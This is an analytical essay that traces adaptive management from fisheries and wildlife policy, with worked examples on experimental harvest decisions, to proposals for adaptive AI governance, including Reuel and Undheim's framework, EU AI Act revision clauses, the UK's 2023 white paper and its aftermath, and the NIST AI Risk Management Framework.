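# Adaptive and Agile AI Governance and Its Debt to Adaptive Management

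## What adaptive management is and how it has fared

Adaptive management is a way of managing fisheries, forests, rivers and other natural systems that nobody fully understands. Managers treat a policy as an experiment. They write down competing explanations of how the system works, act, monitor the results and change the policy in response. The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed the method in the 1970s.

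Adaptive management was designed for decisions that can't wait for better science. A fisheries agency, for example, has to set next year's catch limit whether or not anyone knows what drives the number of fish. Leaving the limit alone while waiting for more evidence is also a policy. Fishing also changes the stock, so old data may no longer describe it. Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, concluded that every major change in harvest policy is already "a perturbation experiment with highly uncertain outcome", and often a badly designed one.

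Rist, in *Adaptive management*, traces the method to this uncertainty and to frustration with attempts to predict ecosystems by modelling alone. The founding book, Holling's *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), grew out of a scientific workshop in 1974. Holling and colleagues wrote it for policy makers and managers who were dissatisfied with the usual environmental impact assessment, in which experts forecast a project's effects and set rules to match. The group tried its alternative on more than 30 real problems, from tourism in the Alps to Canadian fisheries, according to IIASA, the international research institute in Austria that co-sponsored the work. Walters's book, *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986), supplied much of the mathematics.

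### The cycle and its five elements

In adaptive management, scientists, managers and people with a stake in the resource first build a simulation model that predicts what each available policy would do. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, explains that modelling makes the participants state the problem in common terms, weeds out policies that could not do much good, and exposes the gaps in knowledge that make the predictions suspect. Those gaps usually concern processes that nobody can study in a laboratory or on a small plot. The quickest way to fill them is to deliberately change how the real system is managed and observe the results.

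So the next step is to design that change: where to make it, how large, for how long, and against what comparison. The agency then carries it out, monitors the response, checks the response against each prediction and adjusts the policy. After that the cycle begins again with a better model. Authors divide the cycle differently, but it comes down to five elements:

1. A stated objective, so that people can later judge whether the policy worked.
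2. Rival hypotheses about the system, explicit enough to predict different things.
3. Actions chosen to be informative, meaning actions under which those predictions come apart.
4. Monitoring of outcomes: the state of the fish or the river, and not only whether people obeyed the rule.
5. A power or duty to revise, held by someone who can change the policy when the results come in.

A programme can monitor and revise without any rival hypotheses. It will then notice that something went wrong but have little idea why.

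### Trial and error, passive and active

Walters and Holling distinguish three ways to learn from management. In trial and error, which needs no model, the manager starts with more or less haphazard choices and keeps whatever seemed to work. In passive adaptive management, the manager fits a single best model to the data so far, acts as if it were true and updates it as new data arrive. In active adaptive management, the manager considers several models and chooses a policy partly to learn which is right, giving up some short-term performance to do so.

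They objected that the passive form tends to confuse the effects of management with those of the environment. Even in fisheries with more than 50 years of monitoring, people still disputed bitterly whether fishing or the environment had caused a decline. They also objected that the passive form can lock in a mistake, because a wrong model and the right one may predict the same data for as long as the manager acts on the wrong one.

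Their example was the Florida Everglades, where wading birds had declined drastically. In 1985 the authorities adopted a plan to release water in a more natural seasonal pattern, based on the single hypothesis that the birds needed such a pattern. But at least one species might have moved its nesting to the Carolinas, or the birds might have depended on marshes at the edge of the system, mostly outside the plan's reach. If either was true, the birds would fail to recover and the monitoring would not show why.

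A hypothetical fishery yields 100 tonnes a year. Some biologists think that halving the catch for three years would let the stock rebuild and raise the later yield to 160 tonnes a year, while others think the later yield would stay the same. The manager considers the two views equally likely and plans over 20 years, valuing a tonne equally in every year.

| Total catch over 20 years (tonnes) | Stock can rebuild | Stock cannot rebuild |
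|---|---|---|
| Keep catching 100 a year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Halve the catch for 3 years | 2,870 | 1,850 |

The experiment reduces the catch by 50 tonnes a year for three years, or 150 tonnes in total. If the stock rebuilds, the fleet lands an extra 60 tonnes in each of the remaining 17 years, or 1,020 tonnes, for a net gain of 870. If it does not, the fleet loses 150 tonnes. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected gain is (870 − 150) / 2 = 360 tonnes. The experiment is worth running if the chance of recovery is above about 15%.

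Constant fishing would never show which biologists are right. As long as the fleet takes 100 tonnes a year, both camps predict 100 tonnes a year, so 50 years of perfect records would still leave the odds even.

The experiment does change the odds that the stock is recovering. Suppose a survey during the three years finds many young fish, and this result is four times as likely if the stock is recovering as if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by four, so odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, and the probability of recovery rises from 50% to 80%. A second, independent survey with equally strong evidence would raise it to about 94%.

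The same numbers show why a manager might refuse the experiment. Even if it succeeds, the fleet is still behind after five years, having given up 150 tonnes and regained only 120. Discounting also reduces the expected gain, to about 220 tonnes if future catches lose 3% of their value each year and to less than 60 if they lose 10%. The case for experimenting is usually weaker than in this fishery. Walters notes that vertebrate populations seldom respond fully in less than a decade or two, and that management experiments rarely look worthwhile at the discount rates of 3% or more that economic planners use.

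Experiments look better when there are many similar units to manage. Walters and Holling worked through an example with ten units, such as ten lakes, in which a new policy either halves a lake's yield for the year or raises it by 20%. A manager who expected to learn nothing should try the policy only if the probability of failure is below 2/7, or about 29%. When the value of learning is included, it is best to try it on all ten lakes up to a failure probability of about 45%, and on progressively fewer above that. For a single, unique system, experimenting is often not worthwhile. Small, cautious experiments did poorly in such calculations because they reduced the yield and provided little information.

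### The record

The best-known success of adaptive management is the regulation of duck hunting in the United States. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service adopted the approach for its hunting rules in 1995, and its *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes the yearly routine. Biologists estimate duck numbers, habitat and harvest from aerial surveys, leg bands and hunter questionnaires. They combine these estimates with population models and a stated objective, which for the main mallard stocks is to maximise the total harvest over the long term. This produces a table that prescribes one of a few packages of rules, from a closed season to a "liberal" one, for each possible condition of the population. Based on a 2024 count of 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds in the middle of the continent, the prescribed package for 2025 was the liberal one.

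In its early years the programme ran four rival models of those mallards. Each paired one of two views on how strongly crowding reduces breeding with one of two views on whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths or partly replace them. After each survey, biologists gave more weight to the models that had predicted well, using the same Bayesian method as in the fishery. For those mallards, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service now re-estimates the parameters of integrated population models every year instead, which is closer to the passive form, though it still reports model weights for black ducks, scaup and eastern mallards. It also does not pick hunting rules to learn from them. It chose the liberal package for 2024 and its models prescribed the same for 2025, but identical seasons offer little contrast. The programme is strong on all five elements except informative action.

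Revising the hunting limits has recently become easier. Until 2026 the agency had to turn each year's decision into law through at least four official publications, and over the previous eight years the last of them appeared on average seven days before the season opened. In June 2026 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for authorizing seasonal migratory game bird hunting* (2026) ended this annual rulemaking. A memorandum now sets the conditions every three years, or sooner if the decision frameworks prescribe a change, while the surveys and harvest decisions stay annual. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) confirmed the change in August. The regulation now fixes the procedure for revising the limits, and the limits themselves follow from the data. The public has less say than before, because a notice with a 30-day comment period replaces the annual series of proposed rules.

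The Colorado River below Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona is a harder case because there is no second dam for comparison. Researchers instead write several competing models of the river and see which best accounts for the changes after a release of water from the dam, as Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) explain in *Adaptive management of biological systems*. In 1996 the dam's operators released an artificial flood into the Grand Canyon, the first of several. Walters reports that effects on sediment and beaches showed within days or weeks, but the fish would take far longer to respond. The floods also brought environmental goals into conflict. Falcons, songbirds and a trout fishery had done well under the regulated flow, while endangered native fish needed the pre-dam flow. Walters feared a compromise in which small floods rebuilt beaches for boaters and did nothing for the native fish.

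Most adaptive management programmes never got as far as an experiment. By 1997, Walters had taken part in 25 planning exercises over 20 years. Seven led to large experiments, only two of which had adequate controls and replication. Most of the others vanished or got stuck refining their models. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) estimated that there had been more than 100 attempts and judged most of them failures because nobody ever carried out an experimental programme.

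Those are one participant's tallies, mostly from water and fisheries. Westgate and colleagues searched the ecological literature systematically and found much the same. Of 1,336 articles that used the term, 316 emphasised it and 61 claimed to practise the method, describing 54 separate projects. Twenty-seven of the projects had quantitative results, and only 13 compared their results with an underlying conceptual model. The duck programme was one of the few that met all six of the review's criteria. The count may be somewhat low because it covers only published work, and another 58 articles described projects that were just starting.

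### Why programmes stall, and where the method suits

Cost is part of the explanation, because a good experiment needs replication, contrasting treatments and years of measurement. An agency that manages a whole ecosystem also has to track far more than one species of fish. Walters and Holling suspected that larger experiments with cruder monitoring would usually be better value, whereas ecologists tend to prefer smaller experiments with more detailed monitoring.

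Officials also dislike admitting uncertainty. Walters describes agencies that defend a policy as certain to work because they expect politicians to read doubt as weakness. On the Columbia River, dam operators released extra water each spring to help young salmon reach the sea, at a cost of more than $40 million a year in lost power. Other conditions for the salmon were changing at the same time, so nobody could tell whether the water helped. Releasing the extra water only in alternate years would have cost less, and officials would have learned more. Walters grants that delay can be rational for the person in charge, because the drawbacks of an experiment are immediate and the benefits may go to a successor.

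In a comment published with Sustainable Fisheries UW's *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters estimated that perhaps 10 of 50 attempts at adaptive management had led to some change in policy, and that managers took the experimental results seriously in just a few. California's law on marine protected areas required an adaptive approach to evaluation, but there was little commitment to the monitoring that would show whether any of the areas did any good. A legal duty to adapt seems to achieve little unless someone is also required to collect the evidence.

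In *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (2010), J. B. Ruhl and Robert Fischman examined how US agencies' adaptive plans fared before judges. They found that agencies mostly practised a diluted form of adaptive management, which they called "a/m-lite", that looked more like improvised contingency planning than planned learning. The courts were open to the theory but would not accept a promise to adjust later in place of the standards and procedures that statutes require at the start. The method conflicts with the law because agencies need freedom to change course, while the law requires commitments that citizens can enforce. The duck programme eases this conflict by committing in advance to a procedure for changing course, but it can do so only because it has good data and a measurable objective.

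Defenders of the method reply that people use it, or at least its name, in the wrong places. *Deconstructing Adaptive Management*, by Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai, observed that many supposed examples appear to lack the method's essential characteristics, and proposed explicit criteria for deciding when it fits. The work discussed above already suggests that experiments suit repeated decisions over many similar units, with effects that managers can reverse and detect in reasonable time, and that they suit irreversible choices badly. Some experiments would also do too much harm. To learn what drives the Pacific halibut stock, managers would have to keep fishing hard while it declined. Westgate and colleagues point out that the passive form is the sensible choice when more knowledge would hardly improve the outcome.

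Walters answers the objection about risk by saying that critics compare an experiment with a safe alternative that often does not exist, because the existing policy is also a gamble. That seems right for many of the rivers he discusses. But the reply about misuse is also a large concession, because a method that needs replicable units, institutions willing to wait for results, and reversible effects will not suit most environmental disputes.

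### From adaptive management to adaptive governance

In the same comment, Walters added that the few successes all had strong involvement from fishermen or other stakeholders. Sustainable Fisheries UW reports that the study he was discussing manipulated fish stocks in 24 lakes and found that anglers who took part retained more ecological knowledge and were more likely to change their beliefs about stocking. If so much depends on stakeholders, a theory addressed mainly to scientists and managers leaves out a large part of the problem.

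Adaptive governance is an attempt to fill that gap. In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003), Thomas Dietz, Elinor Ostrom and Paul Stern asked how societies can keep shared resources from ruin when no single authority controls them. The requirements they identified include trustworthy information, ways of handling conflict, compliance with rules and readiness for change. They favoured structured discussion between scientists and resource users, and preferred a mix of institutions at several levels to one central plan. In *Adaptive Governance of Social-Ecological Systems* (2005), Carl Folke and colleagues focused on the networks, leaders and bridging organisations that let many bodies learn together and respond to a crisis.

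This broader idea covers questions that Holling and Walters's cycle handles poorly: whose objectives count, who bears the losses from an experiment, and what happens when a river crosses a border. Walters himself had found that conflicts over values blocked more projects than the cycle could handle, and better models do not settle such conflicts.

But the broader idea of adaptive governance is also much less exact. Folke and colleagues kept adaptive management as one component, into which ecological knowledge should feed, but others can use the term without including it. An institution can consult widely, review its rules on schedule and amend them often without writing down competing hypotheses with different predictions, or choosing an action that would distinguish between them. Of the five elements of adaptive management, those are the two that let a manager learn why a policy failed.

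## Reuel and Undheim's case for adaptive governance of generative AI

In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024), Reuel and Undheim of Stanford University applied the environmental idea of adaptive management to systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images and code. They objected that lawmakers tend to write a law and then leave it unchanged for five or ten years, which they thought could work in a mature industry but not in generative AI.

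Several features of generative AI seemed new to Reuel and Undheim. People without technical training can use it, so it spread very quickly. The largest models cost so much that academics struggle to examine them independently. Expert knowledge goes out of date within months, and people at the companies that governments want to regulate hold most of it. One model can also serve a bank, a hospital and a school, which complicates the work of regulators who each cover a single sector. Reuel and Undheim expected large effects on employment too, but their figures, such as 9% of workers displaced, were forecasts by the services company Cognizant.

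### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when technology changes faster than the law that governs it. In a 2019 article that Reuel and Undheim quote, Wendell Wallach and Gary Marchant blamed cumbersome procedures, which leave regulators without suitable rules when a new application begins to affect people. Reuel and Undheim's main example was the EU AI Act. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use. General-purpose models fitted none of the categories, so negotiators later had to add separate rules for them. Reuel and Undheim argued that if those models had become widely used only after the law passed, the Act might have been largely ineffective against them.

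Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, tells this history differently. His employer, the Future of Life Institute, warned about the gap in August 2021. That November, the Slovenian presidency of the EU Council suggested treating general-purpose AI separately. Uuk is defending provisions he helped shape, but his dates suggest that part of the delay was political, since officials had been warned about the gap more than a year before ChatGPT made it hard to ignore.

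Even a government that could amend its AI law in a week would need to know which amendment would help. Reuel and Undheim base most of their argument on speed, but they concede that it remains an open question which measures work for generative AI. That uncertainty is the best reason to borrow adaptive management, which Holling and Walters designed for people who do not know what will work.

Reuel and Undheim reduce the difference between traditional and adaptive governance to three contrasts: traditional governance is slow, has static content and involves few actors, while adaptive governance is fast, has dynamic content and involves many. This makes adaptive governance sound better almost by definition. Speed and wide participation also conflict, because consulting more people usually takes longer. Reuel and Undheim partly admit this when they warn that mass deliberation is costly and can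 end in stalemate.

### Who does what

The framework has five kinds of actor: government, industry, academia, civil society and citizens. All of them should share good practice, collaborate, use what they learn, monitor, inform one another and adapt. Five more activities belong to particular actors.

| Activity | Who does it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Government, industry, civil society | Fund safety research and public education |
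| Anticipate | Government, industry, and either civil society or academia | Plan for possible futures |
| Challenge | Academia, civil society and perhaps citizens | Act as watchdogs |
| Train | Everyone except citizens | Teach policymakers, developers and the public |
| Innovate | Industry, academia | Build tools that reduce risk |

Some entries in the table are hedged because Reuel and Undheim's paper is inconsistent. They assign anticipation to civil society in the text but to academia in their own table, and they include citizens among the challengers in only one of three places.

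This division of labour leaves open who decides. Reuel and Undheim treat all the actors as equally important by default and describe government as a convener, "not as the ultimate judge". Yet they also want binding minimum standards, which only a government can impose. In *Responsible governance of generative AI*, Janssen (2025) identifies a related danger inside organisations, where nobody takes responsibility for a system if nobody understands all of it. He proposes joint accountability. Reuel and Undheim, who rely on his earlier work, give everyone a duty to monitor but do not settle who is accountable when someone fails to do so.

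### The concrete proposals

Reuel and Undheim's proposals for government are more definite. Wallach and Marchant had suggested "governance coordinating committees", in which officials, companies, campaign groups and think tanks would meet outside government. Reuel and Undheim would put these committees inside government. Each committee would have permanent government members who specialise in AI, and would invite outside experts to review technical progress and suggest changes to the rules. Sector agencies would have their own AI staff, and a central AI officer would handle problems that span sectors.

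The first AI law would then give the committees' recommendations a shorter route to becoming binding requirements. It could also set dates for revising the law, with the committees in charge of each revision. Reuel and Undheim do not specify which steps the shorter route would skip. This matters because skipping a parliamentary vote, unlike skipping a duplicate notice, would be harmful.

Reuel and Undheim would begin with pilot programmes for a few measures rather than make every rule adaptive at once. Organisations would have to register AI incidents and development in central databases so that officials could follow trends. Reuel and Undheim also suggest requiring that about 3% of AI investment go to governance and safety, which would be $6 billion of the $200 billion in worldwide investment that they cite as a forecast for 2025. They chose the figure by analogy with American spending on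 research and development, which was 3.4% of GDP, rather than by estimating how much oversight AI needs.

### Two lines of descent

Reuel and Undheim state that they are adopting adaptive governance from environmental governance and expanding it with ideas from other fields. They cite Dietz, Ostrom and Stern's article on the commons, Folke and colleagues' article on social-ecological systems, and a 2004 article on resilience by Brian Walker, Holling and others. They cite neither Holling's 1978 book nor anything by Walters.

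Reuel and Undheim's debt to adaptive management is indirect. They took flexibility, learning and wide participation from the later idea of adaptive governance, but left out adaptive management's cycle of prediction and testing. They report that adaptive governance succeeded in the response to COVID-19 and in sustainability policy, but they do not mention how many adaptive management programmes stalled before the first experiment.

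The other source of adaptive governance is agile software development, in which programmers release a product in short cycles and revise it after each round of feedback. Reuel and Undheim left the citation brackets empty where they introduce it. They reason that policy for software should be flexible and iterative because people make software that way. This does not follow, because a programmer can withdraw a bad update the same evening and see whether the fault has gone, while the effects of a rule on fraud or discrimination may take years to appear. By then, companies have spent money on complying.

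Agile ideas had reached regulators some years earlier. In 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on agile regulatory governance, which encouraged governments to evaluate rules throughout their life, consult widely and cooperate across borders. In a series of reports from the same period, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry described "agile governance" as a repeating cycle of analysing risks, setting goals, designing a system of rules and technology, operating it, evaluating the results and improving it. This looks a lot like Holling and Walters's cycle, but without the rival hypotheses. Reuel and Undheim cite neither the OECD nor the ministry. Their agile sources are mostly writers on digital government and emerging technology, including Janssen, Wallach and Marchant.

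### Pilots without hypotheses

Reuel and Undheim are strongest on two of the five elements of adaptive management, monitoring and the power to revise. They are vague about objectives, mentioning the public good and long-term resilience but leaving each country to choose its own indicators.

Reuel and Undheim suggest that governments build and debate scenarios of AI's future, which is the closest they come to asking for rival hypotheses. But a scenario describes what the technology may become, while a hypothesis in adaptive management has to predict what a rule will do.

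A rise in recorded incidents can mean that AI systems are causing more harm or that companies are reporting more of it. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 serious incidents a year and companies report 20% of them, so the incident register lists 200. The government then introduces a safety rule and makes reporting compulsory. Real incidents fall to 500, but companies now report 60% of them, so the register lists 300. Recorded incidents have risen by half even though real incidents have halved. An official who looks only at the register will conclude that the rule failed. One who had written down both explanations beforehand would know to check the reporting rate as well.

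Reuel and Undheim ask for pilots and for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products or rules under a regulator's supervision. A pilot could be informative only if officials have something to compare it with, but Reuel and Undheim don't require a comparison group or a prediction. Firms that volunteer for a sandbox also probably differ from those that stay away. Reuel and Undheim describe their approach under high uncertainty as "testing things out and revising quickly if measures prove counterproductive", which is trial and error in Walters and Holling's terms.

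In an experiment in the older sense, officials might record how much discrimination they expect outside audits of AI hiring tools to remove, then require those audits in half of a country's regions for two years. This approach best suits rules for the users of AI, because there are thousands of employers, hospitals and schools to compare. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so their regulators are closer to the position of the Colorado River's managers, who have no second dam for comparison.

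### A mistake about the EU threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Article 51(3) provides for updating this number. Reuel and Undheim wrongly criticized the final text for having no such provision and suggested that lawmakers could have added one.

An earlier draft of the EU AI Act already contained the provision, in *Article 52a*. It required the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary through delegated acts, which change parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The reasons it listed included better algorithms, the development that worried Reuel and Undheim. They also described the threshold in operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, but the threshold is the total number of operations used in training.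 The draft also let the Commission classify a model by its capabilities as well as by computing power.

Part of the criticism still applies. Reuel and Undheim also wanted the law to specify criteria that would require a review of the definition, but the phrase "when necessary" leaves that judgement to the Commission.

### The downsides they concede

Reuel and Undheim acknowledge four risks in their approach: weak oversight, shallow analysis, regulatory uncertainty, and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests.

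Reuel and Undheim suggest further layers of review by outside boards and advisory committees to address weak oversight. To address shallow analysis, they would set aside time in each cycle for detailed study and public consultation. Both remedies are sensible but take time, and Reuel and Undheim do not work out how much of the gain in speed would remain. The American duck programme can decide quickly because its objective and models are already settled, but AI regulators have nothing comparable.

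Frequent rule changes also make it hard for companies to plan. Reuel and Undheim recommend sandboxes, published timetables, regular review dates and transition periods in which both the old and the new rules are valid. These are their most convincing remedies, though companies that know when the rules may change still don't know how. Leaving a law unchanged would not remove the uncertainty either. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) cites surveys and studies that link uncertainty about AI regulation in Europe to hesitant investment and uneven preparation. Some of that uncertainty comes from abstract requirements in the AI Act that companies and officials still have to interpret.

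Reuel and Undheim say very little about regulatory capture. They turn almost at once to whether AI systems might one day influence their own regulation. Elsewhere they propose giving independent experts public money and computing power, perhaps in a national body modelled on the UN's climate panel, which would help. But they also say that companies have most of the expertise. If industry experts advise the committees, and the committees' advice becomes law through a shortened process, a company that wants a weaker rule has fewer people to persuade.

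*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats capture as a reason to legislate less. It argues that forecasts of technology are unreliable, that early laws have hidden drawbacks, and that judges should extend general legal principles case by case. Courts do learn from cases, but usually after someone has suffered harm and sued, which is a poor way to deal with damage that spreads quickly. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), answer that waiting is itself a decision, much as Walters and Holling said of leaving a catch limit alone.

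Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want regulators to keep learning throughout the life of a rule. They also raise a difficulty that Reuel and Undheim do not list: rules often persist after the evidence no longer supports them, because rules are hard to agree on and institutions tend to prefer stability. Even a law with all the powers of revision that Reuel and Undheim want can therefore go unrevised.

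### Later proposals: triggers, reviews and tests

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) appeal to adaptive management by name and cite Holling's 1978 book and Reuel and Undheim. They treat AI as a complex system, in which many parts interact and a small failure can spread widely. They argue that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, for example by tightening a safety standard after interim tests reveal a dangerous capability, because the harm from delay often multiplies while the burden of acting early often only adds up. If a harm doubled every month, waiting six months would make it 64 times as large, whereas keeping an extra safeguard for six months would be six times the burden of keeping it for one. How far AI harms follow this pattern depends on how closely AI systems are connected to other systems, a question Kolt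 and colleagues leave to future work.

They also compared how four AI governance frameworks from the United States, China and the EU provide for change. None specified what information would trigger a change. Kolt and colleagues do not necessarily see this as a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency will miss some. That is a fair point about drafting laws, but a regulator who never has to say what evidence would change a rule can always decide that the evidence supports it. Kolt and colleagues take feedback and iteration from Holling, but not the competing models. Precaution makes that omission more serious. If a regulator blocks a model and no disaster follows, people who thought the model was dangerous and people who thought it was harmless will both say they expected this.

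Others want the conditions for action fixed in advance. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that monitoring is not enough without them, because policymakers will step in too early or too late. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, would have legislatures pass laws now that take effect automatically when certain conditions are met. Mounting job losses, for instance, would trigger extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich, while job growth would trigger a different package. Companies would know what to expect. The scheme resembles the duck programme's table of hunting rules, but that table is based on surveys and on models of how hunting affects the birds. Job losses from an ordinary recession could trigger Skladany's law, and it would include no way to tell whether the response had worked.

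Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, sets out the most fully developed system of triggers in *Adaptive regulation* (2026). He examined eight EU digital laws against 14 criteria and found many review clauses but few defined triggers. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), he had called this "sensors without reflexes". Under his scheme a review would start automatically when an indicator, such as the number of harmful incidents or the cost of compliance, passed a set level. Member states representing at least 35% of the EU's population could also demand one. Each scheduled review would have to end in a proposed change or a reasoned defence of the existing rule, and a public log would record what prompted every revision.

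Schrepel responds to the worry about uncertainty by arguing that companies can plan for change if they know the conditions for it. He also comes closer than Reuel and Undheim to informative action. A register cannot record products that a rule kept companies from building, so he suggests exempting some firms in a sandbox and observing what they develop. However, he does not require regulators to write down competing predictions before they act.

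Hugo Roger Paz, an Argentine researcher who studies why engineering students drop out, comes closest to restoring that requirement. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), he describes policies as "hypotheses to be tested" and wants provision for reversing them from the start. He cites neither Holling nor Walters and seems to have reached a similar view independently. A companion paper, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), draws five principles for governing AI from his research on students. One is to keep what was known before an intervention separate from what people learned afterwards, so that hindsight does not affect the assessment. Another is to establish what caused a result, not just what accompanied it. His evidence comes from universities, however, and he only proposes extending the principles to AI.

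Paz also recommends simulating a policy before adopting it. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) develops a method for doing this. The method draws on the views of ordinary people whom AI may harm, and is meant to narrow the options before more expensive studies such as randomised trials. Modelling was also used to narrow the options in Holling and Walters's cycle.

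Paz's main example is hypothetical, but it would make a good experiment. A regulator requires bias audits for high-risk hiring systems. Employers respond by splitting each system into smaller tools that each fall below the threshold or pass the audit, but the combination still discriminates. If the audits work, compliance and hiring outcomes should both improve, whereas if Paz is right, only compliance will improve. A regulator who monitors only compliance would therefore miss the continuing discrimination.

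## Two frameworks without binding force: the UK white paper and the NIST framework

The United States and the United Kingdom had each tried something similar a year before Reuel and Undheim wrote. In early 2023, both governments published non-binding AI frameworks that officials expected to revise as they learned.

### The UK plan

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is a white paper, a document in which ministers set out a policy and invite comments before they legislate. It proposed no AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Regulators of finance, medicines, data protection and other fields would apply five principles under their existing powers. The principles were safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and contestability. Contestability means that people can challenge a decision that harms them, though the plan gave them no new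 right to redress.

Ministers argued that legislating too soon would burden businesses and make it harder to respond as the technology changed. They wanted stronger evidence first, and trusted Parliament to pass targeted measures once the evidence justified them.

The next step would probably be a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. A regulator would have to show that it had considered each principle, but could still decide that its sector needed no action. Ministers expected to introduce the duty when Parliament had time, unless monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles well without it. This condition is the closest either framework comes to tying a decision to a testable hypothesis.

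Monitoring was therefore essential, and the UK government described it as "at the heart of our iterative approach". A central team would gather evidence from regulators, companies and the public, and advise ministers on changes. Other central functions would keep a register of AI risks, scan for new developments and support sandboxes. The government would run all of this itself at first, which meant assessing its own framework, but it was open to using an independent body later.

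The government had not yet decided what to measure. It named six qualities that the framework should have, including "pro-innovation", "proportionate" and "trustworthy", and promised to check whether the framework reduced unacceptable risks. But its consultation asked the public how best to measure the framework's impact, and the government did not specify what result would make the legal duty necessary. The white paper's main evidence for sandboxes was that the financial regulator's sandbox had worked with more than 800 businesses and brought their products to market an estimated 40% faster. These figures don't show how customers fared.

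### The critics' reply

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of AI, replied in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that large parts of the economy, such as recruitment, had no regulator able to apply the principles. The Institute also doubted that regulators would give principles without legal force much priority, and called for a statutory duty and more money. Some regulators had already told the government that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles.

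*Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023) is more favourable to the design. It accepts that regulators who know their sectors could produce good and novel rules, but criticises central government's growing emphasis on promoting innovation. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at Bristol, noticed that most of the new money and practical power was going instead to a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. That taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The UK built a serious capacity to monitor AI, but testing models cannot show whether the five principles are working.

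### What happened to the plan

The law firm Walker Morris (2023) reported that the government planned to answer the consultation within six months, but the answer took more than ten. In February 2024 the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* kept the voluntary approach but made a case for later introducing binding requirements on the most advanced general-purpose systems. Of the £100 million that came with the response, £10 million was for regulators' own capabilities, as PoliticsHome reported, and nearly £90 million was for nine research hubs.

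The government also asked the main regulators to publish plans by 30 April 2024. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper*, each plan was to cover the steps the regulator was taking, the AI risks in its sector, its skills and its intentions for the next 12 months. The Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and others published theirs. The plans are a useful record of activity, but the government had not asked for evidence that anyone was better protected.

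| Promise in March 2023 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulators explain how they apply the principles | Main regulators published plans in spring 2024 |
| A central team assesses risks across sectors | Government had recruited a team by March 2024 |
| A first public evaluation of the framework, after a year or more | No sign of one |
| A legal duty on regulators, unless monitoring shows it is unnecessary | Not introduced |
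| A sandbox involving several regulators | Four regulators piloted an advice service from 2024; ministers proposed a wider scheme in 2025 |

The government built part of the central function, including a new risk team described by Mayer Brown (2024), another law firm. But ministers do not appear to have published an evaluation or changed any rule because of one. By the white paper's own reasoning, the government should have introduced the duty unless monitoring showed that it was unnecessary. It did not introduce the duty, and it does not appear to have published evidence that the duty was unnecessary.

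The policy changed through politics instead, when Labour won the July 2024 election and promised in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme, to seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later there was still no dedicated AI law. In September 2026 Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a government spokesperson who conceded that "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be sufficient. The following month Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

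By December, the government wanted common international safeguards before a domestic law and hoped to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get them, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). International Business Times UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026) reported that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed a dedicated law because Britain might lose access to advanced models if it adopted rules alone. A government could test this prediction by checking whether companies withhold models from countries that have such laws.

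Ministers had justified waiting by saying that Parliament could act quickly when needed. That confidence also looks misplaced, because a bill first has to get through a divided government. The white paper had set out to replace a confusing "patchwork" of rules, but in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* still listed fragmented regulation, gaps in protection and the lack of an effective remedy among the problems.

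The most experimental British proposal is the AI Growth Lab, which the government opened for comment in October 2025. Officials would relax particular rules for selected firms, under supervision and for a limited time, and could make the change permanent if the trial went well. This would at least vary the rules and observe the result. But the trials would reveal only whether existing rules are too strict, not where new ones are needed, because they test only the removal of rules.

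Ministers could have tested the legal duty in much the same way, by imposing it on some regulators two years before the others. If the duty made a difference, those regulators should then have issued more guidance than the rest, and the firms they supervise should have corrected more faults. Sectors differ too much for this to be a clean experiment, but it would have produced more evidence than treating every regulator alike.

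### What the NIST framework asks of organisations

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023 because Congress had instructed it to. The framework is for organisations that build or use AI, whereas the white paper mostly addressed regulators. NIST divided these organisations' work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

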